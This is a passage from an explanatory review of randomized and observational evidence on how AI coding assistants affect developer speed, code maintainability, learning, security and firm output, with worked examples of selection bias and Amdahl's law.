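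The change since early 2025 looks more solid. Chance alone would rarely have moved the estimate from 19% more time with AI to 18% less if the two experiments had sampled developers and tasks equally well. But the samples weren't equally good, which is METR's main reason for distrusting the comparison.

### Missing people and missing tasks

More developers than before told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI. One from the original trial wanted to help update the evidence but also said, "I really like using AI!" If the developers who stay away are the ones AI helps most, the average benefit measured among participants is too low. METR thinks this is likely because the missing developers have the highest expectations of AI. However, this reasoning depends on those expectations being at least roughly right, and the developers in the 2025 trial had high expectations too.

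Developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand. If that estimate was correct, the experiment missed tasks on which AI would have cut the time by 90%.

For example, a developer might have 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. If AI would cut the time by 10% on 70 of them and by 80% on the other 30, the whole list would take 63 + 6 = 69 hours with AI, a saving of 31%. But if the developer submits only the 70 tasks where AI helps little, the researchers will find a saving of 10%. Timing the work more carefully or recruiting more such developers would not correct this underestimate.

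The 30% to 50% in METR's survey is a share of developers, though, not tasks. Suppose 40 of 100 developers hold back the 30 tasks where AI would help them most, and the other 60 submit everything. The researchers will then find a saving of about 24%, much closer to the true 31%. METR also notes that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. It doesn't estimate the size of that minority, which heavily affects the estimated saving. The table starts from the combined saving of 6% and shows what the saving on all tasks would be under different assumptions about the missing tasks.

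| Share of work missing (in hours by hand) | Missing tasks save 20% | Missing tasks save 50% | Missing tasks save 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| 40% | 12% | 24% | 36% |

We can't determine from the recorded times which cell is right, because they contain no information about tasks that nobody submitted. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty.

The lower pay probably made both problems worse. METR believes that developers became choosier mainly because they expected more from AI, but that the cut from $150 to $50 an hour also contributed. The cut makes the two experiments harder to compare, even for the ten people who took part in both, since they may have submitted tasks at $150 that they would have withheld at $50.

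Selection can also hide improvements in AI. Suppose that one year AI saves 15% on every task and developers submit all their tasks, so researchers measure a 15% saving. The next year AI saves 31% overall, as in the example, but developers hold back the 30 tasks it does best. The measured saving falls to 10%, even though the real saving has roughly doubled.

### After the coin flip

If developers hold back a task before it is randomly assigned, the remaining tasks still form two similar groups, and the result is a fair estimate for tasks like those. Dropping a task after assignment is more damaging, because the two groups may then differ in difficulty. In the second experiment, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

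Suppose each condition starts with ten tasks that take one hour by hand and ten that take five, and AI halves the time for all of them, a true saving of 50%. If developers without AI give up on five of the long tasks, the average time for their finished tasks falls from 3 hours to 2 hours 20 minutes, and AI appears to save only 36%. Adjusting for the developers' own forecasts would correct this if they knew in advance which tasks were long, but not if they found out halfway through. The bias would go the other way if they mostly dropped quick chores that weren't worth doing by hand.

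Some developers also told METR that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI. The time saving understates the benefit of AI if the work done with it was better, and overstates the benefit if the work was worse. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used data from the 2025 trial to compare the code of the ten developers who had tasks in both conditions. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval), but the extra lines could be useful tests or padding.

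Agents also changed what people chose to work on, and some participants said they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suited AI. This works in the opposite direction from the other distortions, because time savings on tasks chosen with AI in mind tend to exceed the gain in value. In its note on task substitution, METR derives this rule for people who divide their time well, but warns that in practice people rely on expected savings, which may be wrong. When developers keep the tasks that suit AI best out of the study, the sample looks more like pre-AI work, so the measured saving could also be smaller than the gain in value.

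### Timing a job that an agent does in the background

Timing a task is harder when developers do something unrelated while an agent is running, as some participants in the second experiment often did.

Suppose a developer has two jobs. Job A takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, it takes 10 minutes to write the instructions, 40 for the agent to run and 10 to check the result. While the agent runs, the developer does job B by hand, which takes 40 minutes. Both jobs are finished in 60 minutes instead of the 100 they would take without AI, so the real saving is 40%.

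If the developer records job A from start to finish, it took 60 minutes and AI saved no time. If the developer records only active working time, it took 20 minutes and AI saved 67%. Active time gives the correct total for the two jobs (20 + 40 = 60), while start-to-finish time counts the 40 minutes spent on the other job twice. If some people in an experiment record active time and others record start-to-finish time, the average is hard to interpret.

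Developers can record even active time under the wrong job. Suppose a developer working on job B stops to check on an agent doing job A, and the break in concentration makes B take 50 minutes instead of 40. Using AI on job A caused the extra 10 minutes, but the developer will record them under job B. If AI wasn't allowed on B, AI looks better than it is, because the 10 minutes are missing from the AI task and added to the task it is compared with.

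Better record-keeping can't fully solve the timing problem because, as METR notes, economics has no standard method for dividing a person's time into tasks. The experiment's rules also limit how much people can gain from working in parallel. A developer who normally runs four agents at once can't do so if random assignment rules out AI for two of the four tasks. METR considers the timing problem less serious than the missing people and tasks. That seems reasonable for data from a period when only some participants used several agents, but the problem will get worse as more people work that way.

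### What "very weak evidence" covers

Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The later experiment had better tools and developers with more practice using them, but it also had different people, different tasks and lower pay, and nobody can separate the effects of these changes.

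METR also describes its estimate as a likely lower bound on the true effect, and the largest distortions do seem to make AI look worse than it is. But the lower bound is uncertain, because uneven quality and misattributed time could bias the results in the other direction, and each estimate has its own margin of error. The 4% time saving estimated for new developers doesn't prove that AI saves at least 4%, because the confidence interval includes tasks taking 9% longer.

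### Does refusal prove a large benefit?

Developers' refusal to work without AI, even for money, suggests but does not prove that it helps them a lot. Kwa makes a similar argument for a large benefit, writing that AI helped enough for developers' preferences to rule out a randomized trial.

The pay strengthens this argument. A developer might have ten jobs that each take two hours by hand and all need doing anyway. If AI halves the time, the developer can finish them in 10 hours outside the experiment. In the experiment, with AI forbidden for five of the jobs, the developer works 15 hours and earns $750, which is $150 for each of the five extra hours.

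| Saving the developer expects from AI | Hours outside the experiment | Hours inside it | Total pay | Pay per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 19 | $950 | $950 |
| 50% | 10 | 15 | $750 | $150 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | $550 | $61 |

A developer who expected to save 10%, and cared only about time, would be refusing $950 for an hour's work. People who refuse therefore probably either expect AI to save them a lot of time or have some other reason for not wanting to work without it. (The calculation assumes that they have the extra hours to spare, which someone with a full-time job may not.)

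Developers may refuse to work without AI because they expect it to save them time, but the 2025 trial showed that such expectations can be wrong. Developers who mistakenly believe AI saves them time would refuse just as readily as those who are right.

Comfort is another possible reason. Most of the developers in the 2025 trial kept using Cursor afterward, although AI had slowed down the group as a whole. Kwa suggests that people might spend more time on AI-written code than it is worth because of convenience, fun or company policy, and adds that writing code is often more fun than it used to be. A participant in the second experiment compared doing too much work without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison doesn't show whether the developer would miss the speed or the ease.

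Some developers may also be out of practice at coding without AI. Suppose a task took someone 60 minutes by hand in 2022. After a few years of relying on AI, the same person needs 75 minutes by hand, or 45 with AI. An experiment today would find a saving of 40%, but the saving compared with 2022 is only 25%. The first figure is useful to a manager thinking of turning the tools off tomorrow, and the second to someone asking how much AI has raised productivity since 2022. We can't infer from refusals to work without AI how common this loss of skill is, since developers who have simply gained a better tool would also prefer to keep using it.

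METR's survey of technical workers included a hypothetical question about how much money they would accept to give up their AI tools. The answers can show how strongly people want to keep AI, but they don't separate the value of any time saved from the value of easier or more enjoyable work.

Developers' refusal to work without AI is good evidence that many of them value it, and some evidence that it saves them time on the tasks they won't do without it. But we can't infer from this how much time AI saves.

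### Other ways to run the comparison

METR has listed several ways to replace or supplement its design. The table compares three experiments from that list with a fourth that METR tried later in 2026.

| Design | What it can estimate | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Short, well-paid trial on people's own tasks | The effect of AI for some people who would refuse a longer trial | Effects that take months, and effects on tasks people postpone |
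| Assigning people instead of tasks | The effect on a whole week's work, including parallel agents | Small effects, unless the trial is large, and effects on people who won't go without AI |
| Task set by the researchers | The effect on a job that nobody can hold back | The effect on ordinary work |
| Comparing two AI models | The gain from using one model instead of the other | The effect of either model compared with no AI |

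Short, well-paid trials could bring in more of the developers who now stay out, while keeping the work realistic. Someone who won't give up AI for half of several months' work might do so for a week if the pay were high enough. But developers can postpone a task for a week more easily than for months, so they could still hold back the tasks where AI helps them most. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking for a complete list of upcoming work before explaining the rules. They could also vary the pay at random. If the estimated time saving were higher in the better-paid groups, that would suggest reluctant developers gain more from AI.

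If researchers randomize people instead of tasks, each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Once people know their group, they have no reason to withhold particular tasks. Those with AI can also run as many agents as they like, and researchers can count what they finish in a week without dividing their time between tasks. But half of the participants have to give up AI completely, so METR expects more people to refuse to take part. People may also drop out when they learn their group, which would undo some of the random assignment.

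This design also has less power to detect an effect. With 57 people in two equal groups, and average task times that typically vary by about half from one developer to another, the standard error would be around 13 percentage points. That is about twice the standard error implied by the published interval for the new developers in the second experiment. Researchers could reduce the error by first recording how fast each developer usually works, but developers now usually work with AI.

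When researchers set the task, developers can't keep it out of the experiment, and they only have to work without AI for a few hours. But the result applies only to that task, and the HTTP-server trial shows how hard it is to generalize such a result to ordinary work. Set tasks are more useful for tracking change over time, provided that researchers repeat them exactly. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists standardized task libraries and versioned copies of the test setup among emerging solutions. With these, a later team could repeat an experiment with a new model and know that nothing else about the test had changed.

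METR also plans to use data from normal work, questionnaires, and tests of what agents can do by themselves. These methods don't require anyone to work without AI, but they don't provide a randomized comparison. For instance, METR mentions aggregate statistics showing that Claude Code writes about 4% of commits on GitHub. That figure measures use of the tool, but not how long people would have taken to write the same code themselves, or whether they would have written it at all.

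### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

In November 2026 Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud at METR published a pilot of the fourth design. They randomly assigned participants to work with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new examples.

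People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after 8 hours, a speed ratio of about 1.8.

This design avoids several of the problems in the second experiment. Nobody had to work without AI, so developers who refuse to do so could take part. Participants couldn't hold back the task, and the running time of a script is easier to compare than the quality of two pull requests. Only active time counted toward the eight hours, so participants didn't use them up while the model worked alone. But the ratio doesn't measure total elapsed time. If one model spends much longer running by itself, its users could save working time and still finish later.

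The task may also suit AI unusually well, because an agent can run the script, see how long it took and try again. Much of research has no such quick measure of success. The ratio applies to only one level of performance, and since the easiest improvements usually come early, a lower or higher target could give a different ratio for the same two models.

The pilot cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI. For the same task and the same target,

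ratio of Fable 5 to no AI = ratio of Fable 5 to Opus 4.6 × ratio of Opus 4.6 to no AI

The pilot measured only how much faster people work with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, which was 1.8 times. If people with Opus 4.6 work three times as fast as people without AI, then Fable 5 makes them 5.4 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 makes no difference, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 halves their speed, Fable 5 leaves them slightly slower than they would be without AI. Prior knowledge about the models makes that last case hard to believe for this task, but nothing the researchers measured is evidence against it.

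Researchers could track progress by comparing each new model with the previous one and multiplying the ratios, but errors would build up with every step, and the chain would still need a comparison with no AI at one end. METR could get that comparison by paying a third group to do the same eight-hour task without AI. If that group reached the level reached with Opus 4.6 within the eight hours, the researchers could calculate the missing ratio directly. Otherwise, they would know only that Opus 4.6 had made people faster, and they would have to pay the group to keep working to find out by how much.

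## Code quality, maintenance and learning

An hour saved on writing code is worth less if the code then takes longer to change. Programmers fix bugs in old code, add features and adapt it to other software, often without having written the original. Maintainability is the ease with which someone else can later change the code. If a coding assistant makes code less maintainable, the real saving is

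net saving = time saved now − number of later changes × extra time per change

Suppose an assistant saves 30 minutes on a job, but each later change to the code takes 10 minutes longer. After three changes, the saving is gone. A trial that stops timing when the code passes its tests measures only the initial saving.

The saving also shrinks if the programmer learns less from the work and is slower the next time. Few trials have measured either cost.

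### Handing the code to someone else

*Echoes of AI*, by Markus Borg and colleagues, reports what they describe as the first randomized trial to focus on maintainability. The trial ran in late 2024 and early 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small recipe website written in Java, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly gave each of 75 new participants one of these solutions to extend without AI. Forty people got code written with AI and 35 got code written without it.

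| Result of the second phase | Code first written with AI | Code first written without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 min | 173 min | 37 min less (90 less to 38 more) |
| CodeHealth score, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.05 higher (0.03 lower to 0.12 higher) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | None (1 point lower to 1 point higher) |

CodeHealth is an automatic score that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. Borg works for CodeScene, which developed the score. Test coverage is the share of lines of code that the automatic tests run. None of the three differences is statistically significant.

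The 30.7% median time saving comes from the first phase, which wasn't randomized. To discourage cheating, the researchers let people work the way they preferred, so the AI group consisted of developers who already liked using AI. That group also contained more Java beginners, which may have hidden some of the benefit, but people who like AI may be the ones it helps most. Borg and colleagues say the first-phase findings are observational and don't support causal claims.

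This choice also limits what the second phase can show. Random assignment made the two groups of maintainers comparable, but the developers who had written the code still differed. The trial therefore compares inheriting code from developers who choose to use AI with inheriting it from developers who don't. If AI made code worse but its users were better at writing maintainable code, the two effects could cancel out. One analysis adjusts for the original developers' Java skill and AI experience, but it can't adjust for unrecorded differences.

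### What the null result can exclude

Borg and colleagues had calculated that the second phase needed 128 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With 75 people, the chance was about 57%. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more, so the researchers treat the result as evidence against large effects but inconclusive about small or moderate ones.

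The completion times were also very noisy. About half the participants took breaks, and for them the researchers mostly had to rely on their own estimates of how long they had worked. The researchers deliberately didn't specify how good the code had to be, and some participants did the minimum while one spent about 13 hours on the second task.

Relative to the 173-minute median, the confidence interval runs from roughly 50% less time to 20% more. Inheriting the AI users' code is therefore unlikely to double the time needed for the next change, but it could increase it by 20%.

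An increase of that size could outweigh the time AI saves on the first job. If that job also takes 173 minutes by hand and AI saves 30.7% of that, the saving is 53 minutes. At the unfavorable end of the interval, each later change would take an extra 38 minutes, so two changes would more than cancel the saving. At the favorable end, each later change would take 90 minutes less. The data are compatible with both, although the best single estimate is that the AI users' code was quicker to extend.

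The data do little to settle the question, because the result of a second analysis depended heavily on its starting assumption about the effect. The analysis was Bayesian, which means that it combined this assumption with the data. With a neutral assumption, it gave a 76% probability that code written with AI by a habitual user was quicker to extend, but with a pessimistic one the probability was about 38%.

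The main confidence interval is probably also a little too narrow. The 75 maintainers worked on only 51 different solutions, and people who inherit the same code face the same difficulties, but the analysis treats all 75 as independent.

A single change to a small program also can't show what happens as code accumulates. Four of the AI users added more than 2,000 lines each in the first phase, and one added 10,788, mostly comments, tests and a large styling library. Nobody working without AI added more than 660. The median AI solution was shorter, at 123 added lines compared with 166 without AI. But a company has to maintain the few very large contributions as well as the typical ones, and Borg and colleagues worry more about the growing volume of code than about the quality of individual files.

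### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers learn less when an assistant helps them. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship program there. Their 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. (A library is ready-made code that programmers can use in their own programs.)

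Participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone could search the web and read instructions explaining the parts of Trio they needed. A randomly chosen half could also use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write complete solutions. Afterward, everyone was quizzed on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors, without using AI.

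The average quiz score was 50% in the AI group and 67% in the other group, a gap of 17 percentage points, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The published effect size implies a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 27 percentage points, so AI probably reduced learning in this trial, but the reduction could have been slight or severe.

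The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, out of roughly 25 minutes. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from about seven minutes saved to three minutes lost. The recorded times probably understate the saving, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. This result therefore doesn't contradict the trials that found savings of around a fifth.

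An earlier pilot with 20 people did find a significant time saving. Screen recordings showed that several people without AI had struggled with ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added hints about that syntax to the main trial's instructions. This may be why the saving shrank, although such a small pilot could also have exaggerated the saving.

The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors while coding, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by fixing their own mistakes. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately, because it randomly assigned access to AI, not the number of errors.

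The researchers also watched the recordings to see how people had used the chatbot, and sorted them into six groups.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let AI take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
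| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning, because nobody assigned participants to these groups. People who ask about concepts may be more curious or already know more, and might have scored well whatever they did. The 12 people in the three higher-scoring groups averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average for everyone who worked without AI. A fairer comparison would be with similarly curious people who worked without AI, who may have scored well above 67%.

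Anthropic says that this part of the study doesn't establish a causal link. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a separate paper on AI and skill formation, also distinguishes the randomized effect on scores from the descriptive comparison of usage styles. Researchers could test the advice by giving all participants the same chatbot and telling a randomly chosen half to ask for an explanation before using any code.

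The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't measure what participants would have remembered a month later. They were also told to work as fast as possible and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. A developer who needs a library for one afternoon may lose nothing by not learning it, but someone who will maintain code that depends on it for years could lose much more than the two minutes saved.

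### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Balepur and colleagues studied a related problem, programmers' failure to understand their own code. Their 54 students built the browser game with either a coding agent or a restricted chatbot, then answered questions about the code they had just submitted. For example, they had to recognize which functions it contained or predict what would happen if a certain part changed. Students who had used the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a large difference. They knew they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent.

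The students then had 20 minutes to add colored symbols, a reset button and another way to win. This time everyone could use only the restricted chatbot. The students who had used the agent did only slightly better than the others, even though they started from much more complete programs.

When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first program, the former agent users did worse on the second task than the former chatbot users. The researchers take this as a sign that poor understanding offset part of the advantage of having better code. However, the adjustment undoes some of the random assignment. A student who got as far with the chatbot as others did with the agent was probably already a better programmer, and so likely to do better on the second task too.

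The agent users also had less practice with the chatbot, only a five-minute warm-up, which may have held them back. In the randomized comparison, they understood their code much less well but weren't clearly worse at extending it. The additions were small, though, and their poorer understanding might have mattered more if the code had contained a subtle bug.

### Security flaws

Working code can still be insecure. For example, a program that connects to a bank's server without checking the server's identity will appear to work until an attacker impersonates the server.

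Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, ran a randomized trial on mistakes of this kind. They recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each did one task with Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4o, and another without AI. The researchers randomized the order and which task was done with Copilot. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server, and the other was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The researchers told all participants that security would be assessed.

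Developers produced more working code with Copilot, especially on the harder task, but their code wasn't significantly more secure. Only two mentioned security in their prompts, and many didn't realize their finished code was insecure.

Unfinished code complicates this comparison because a program that doesn't connect can't have an insecure connection. If Copilot helps more people get a connection working, more of them can also set it up insecurely. Mousavi and colleagues note that many security mistakes appear only once the basic code works. Copilot could therefore make working programs somewhat safer without reducing the number of insecure ones.

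Earlier experiments had conflicting results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), people using an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model were more likely to introduce security flaws on most tasks. They were also more likely to rate their insecure answers as secure. Mousavi and colleagues describe two other studies with more favorable results. In one, 58 students with Codex wrote more correct code and had at most 10% more critical security bugs. In the other, with 25 participants, Copilot improved security on a complex problem but not on a simpler one.

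These studies had few participants and used models that are now old. The safest conclusion is that many developers didn't ask the assistant for secure code and trusted its output more than they should have. These habits could still cause trouble with a better model, but how much would depend on how often the model writes insecure code when the prompt doesn't mention security.

There is little randomized evidence on other aspects of quality. Borg and colleagues describe a six-week experiment at the Australian bank ANZ, in which about 100 people using Copilot finished short Python tasks 42.3% faster and wrote code with fewer bugs. In the larger company trials of Copilot, the only direct check on whether the code worked was whether it built successfully. The build success rate changed little at Microsoft and fell at Accenture.

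### Do the costs arrive later?

Some people argue that short trials overstate the benefits of AI because they end before the drawbacks appear. Programmers save time the same day, but badly designed code may not cause trouble for months, and it may then slow down a colleague who was never in the trial. Companies could therefore see faster work at first and slower work later, as difficult code builds up and fewer people understand it.

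Some observational studies fit this account. Borg and colleagues cite a study of 806 GitHub projects in which adopting Cursor led to much more output, but also to more complex code and more warnings from automatic checks. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that after projects adopted agents, complexity and warnings rose consistently, while output rose meaningfully only in projects new to AI. These studies didn't randomly assign the tools, so selection effects may explain some of the changes. Warnings are also only a rough guide to how long future changes will take.

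Other observational evidence points the opposite way. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents and comparable human contributors for 90 days after they were merged. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than the human code, and the agents' code overall contained fewer patterns associated with security problems. The agents differed a lot, with developers undoing Codex's changes at half the human rate and Devin's at 1.3 times the human rate.

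However, the result per line doesn't account for how much code agents write. If an agent writes 150 lines for a feature that a person would write in 100, and each line needs the same upkeep, the agent's version needs 50% more upkeep. People may also give agents easier jobs, and 90 days is short for software that a company may keep for a decade.

The strongest evidence against this argument comes from the trial by Borg and colleagues, the only one to test later maintenance directly, which did not find that AI-assisted code was harder for the next developer to change. This is good evidence that such code is not a disaster to maintain, but weaker evidence that it is not somewhat harder to change, because the trial couldn't rule out an extra 38 minutes on the next change. Participants also used tools from before coding agents became common, and none reported that an agent had done the whole first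 task alone.

Short trials can also miss later benefits, such as an extra test that catches a bug after a year. In the first phase of the maintainability experiment, 46% of the solutions written with AI added new tests, compared with 31% of those written without it, although developers in that phase had chosen whether to use AI.

The next developer to change the code is increasingly also an agent. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this case using public collections of real programming tasks. They removed the code inside certain functions in a project, had an agent write it again, and kept only versions that passed the same tests as the human original. The agent then tried to fix a bug or add a feature, starting once from its own version and once from the human one.

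Four models and four collections of tasks gave 16 comparisons. Agents succeeded less often with the agent-written code in 12 of them, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They succeeded more often with it in three and equally often in one. The average across all 16 was a modest drop of about 4 points.

The design may favor the human code. The tests for the later task came from a project that contained the human version, and the models may have seen that public project in training. Still, both versions had passed the same tests at the start, so a trial that ended there would have found no difference in quality between them.

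Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain why the agent-written versions caused more failures. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors explained more. This is a reason to be cautious about judging maintainability by automatic scores, perhaps including the CodeHealth score in the trial with human maintainers.

Tidy code may still matter if agents do most of the maintenance. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared matched clean and untidy versions of code on 33 tasks. Agents were no more likely to finish tasks in the clean version, but they left a smaller footprint while working. The study doesn't show whether this difference adds up over years of changes.

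## From a trial result to a firm's output

A trial may find that programmers work 27% faster with an assistant. It doesn't follow that a company buying the assistant will produce 27% more software. That conclusion needs five further premises:

1. The company's programmers would gain as much as the people in the trial.
2. Their work resembles the trial's tasks.
3. They have the same tools, or tools that help equally.
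4. The effect stays the same as people learn and habits change.
5. The rest of the company can specify, review, test and release more software when programmers write more code.

For the whole economy to gain, the extra software must also be valuable to customers, and not merely win them from another firm.

Random assignment supports none of these premises, because it only makes the comparison inside the trial fair. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) names three common threats to applying a result outside the trial: the participants may differ from the people a decision concerns, users' skill may develop along with the technology, and the baseline may shift. One researcher interviewed for the paper complained that how well people use AI for a task today is often confused with how well they would use it after a few years of practice. A company signing a three-year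 contract mostly needs to know the latter, but a trial measures the former.

### Why one trial found a loss

The first three premises matter more because the trials found different effects. The trial at Google estimated that developers took 21% less time with AI, while the 2025 trial of open-source developers found that they took 19% more. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If AI had the same proportional effect in both settings, the published intervals imply that a gap this large would appear in only about one in a hundred pairs of trials.

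| Possible explanation | Has a trial tested it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' experience | Yes, by comparing groups within trials | Newer staff usually gained more, but not at Google; imprecise |
| Familiarity with the code | Yes, by comparing tasks within the 2025 trial | Larger slowdown on familiar tasks; about half the tasks rated |
| Size of the code base | No | Compatible with the data |
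| Generation of tool | Partly, by comparing one tool with another | Newer tools did better on set tasks; no group without AI |
| Outcome measured | Yes, by measuring several outcomes in one trial | The answer can change a lot |

The trials provide weaker evidence about how experience and familiarity change AI's effect than about the effect itself. Researchers could randomly assign AI, but not a developer's experience. The 2025 trial gives fair estimates of AI's effect on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but the difference between them could come from something other than familiarity, such as familiar tasks depending more on unwritten rules. A trial could largely separate these explanations by giving each developer some tasks in their own project and similar ones in a stranger's, and randomly assigning AI for each task.

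Experience alone probably doesn't explain the loss. In the main analysis of the Microsoft trial, longer-serving developers also produced more pull requests with Copilot, though the increase was smaller than for their newer colleagues. Google's senior engineers seemed to gain more than junior ones. The 16 developers in the 2025 trial differed in having worked on the same project for an average of five years.

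The size of the code base is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it. The set tasks that produced the biggest gains were small programs that were also new to the participants and came with complete instructions and automatic tests to show when the work was finished. Any of these differences would fit the results equally well.

Differences between generations of tools can't easily explain why the trials found opposite effects. Programmers saved time with the Copilot of 2022 and lost time with the much stronger models of early 2025, so better tools would have to have made matters worse, perhaps because people delegated more than they should. The generation of tool is a much bigger concern for anyone applying these results now. Becker and colleagues began their second experiment to see how the effect was changing, but so many developers avoided working without AI that the answer is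 still unclear.

A better model also may not lead to more finished work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes a natural experiment studied by Yining Hua of Harvard. A US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026. Until access returned on July 1, most of the Claude Code users who had relied on it used the older Opus 4.8. The rate at which their pull requests were merged barely changed. Five model upgrades during 2026 also brought no reliable rise in merged work, while starting to use a coding agent brought a much larger increase.

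That result is compatible with METR's pilot, in which people with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 is a later model than Opus 4.6, and the cutoff lasted less than three weeks, so some of the merged code would have been written before it. The pilot also timed a job that one person could finish alone. A pull request has to wait for approval, so a slower model makes little difference if that wait is the main delay.

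The measured effect depends on which outcome is chosen, even when the developers and the tool stay the same. At Accenture, estimates for the same developers ranged from 4% fewer commits to 92% more builds. The choice of outcome explains less of the disagreement between the timed trials. The 2025 trial included time spent on reviewers' requests, which the set-task trials left out, but most of the slowdown happened before review.

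Familiarity with the code is the best supported of the five explanations, although the evidence for it is only moderate. It should also worry employers most, because their staff spend much of their time on code they know, while most of the trials that found large gains gave people code they had never seen.

### When coding is only part of the job

Suppose the first four premises hold and AI halves the time a company's programmers spend coding. They also attend meetings, work out what customers want, review colleagues' code and deal with failures. If coding is 30% of the job and the rest takes as long as before, 100 hours of work falls to 70 + 15 = 85 hours. The programmers save 15% of their time and work 100 ÷ 85 ≈ 1.18 times as fast.

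The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

overall speed ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ r)

where s is the share of time spent coding and r is the speed ratio for coding alone. The table applies it to several values, including the 0.84 of the 2025 trial and the adjusted 1.27 from Google.

| Share of job spent coding | r = 0.84 | r = 1.27 | r = 2 | r = 10 | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
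| 30% | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.33 |

In the first row, speeding up coding from twice as fast to ten times as fast raises the overall ratio less than you might expect, and even instant coding makes the whole job only 43% faster. As the tool improves, the overall gain soon depends more on the share of time spent coding than on the quality of the tool.

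The same calculation lowers estimates for the whole economy. If Peng and colleagues' 55.8% time saving applied to all the work that Americans in computing jobs were paid for in 2021, it would be worth $259 billion a year. If only 30% of that work is coding, the figure drops to $78 billion. Both figures are based on the assumption that every programmer gains as much as a freelancer writing a simple web server.

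The formula also assumes that AI doesn't change the time spent on the other 70% of the job. AI could shorten some of that work, for instance by drafting documents or summarizing meetings, but it could also lengthen it. Suppose code review takes 10 of the original 100 hours. If reviews take 50% longer because the code is harder to trust, the total is 90 hours instead of 85, and the ratio falls from 1.18 to 1.11. If they take two and a half times as long, AI saves no time overall.

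A team can run into a harder limit than an individual. Suppose five programmers each submit four pull requests a week, and one senior engineer can review 22. The team finishes 20 a week. If AI doubles the programmers' submissions to 40, the engineer can still review only 22, so output rises by 10% and the review queue grows by 18 a week.

The company can fix much of this by having the programmers share the reviewing. If they review as quickly as the senior engineer and together spend about three days a week on it, the team can finish about 35 pull requests a week, 75% more than before AI. A study done soon after adoption might therefore find a much smaller gain than a later one would. How quickly firms adjust depends on whether they trust people other than senior engineers to approve code.

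### What happened at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed work from when code is written to when it is released. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The data cover about 300 million events, such as commits, meetings and completed tasks, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

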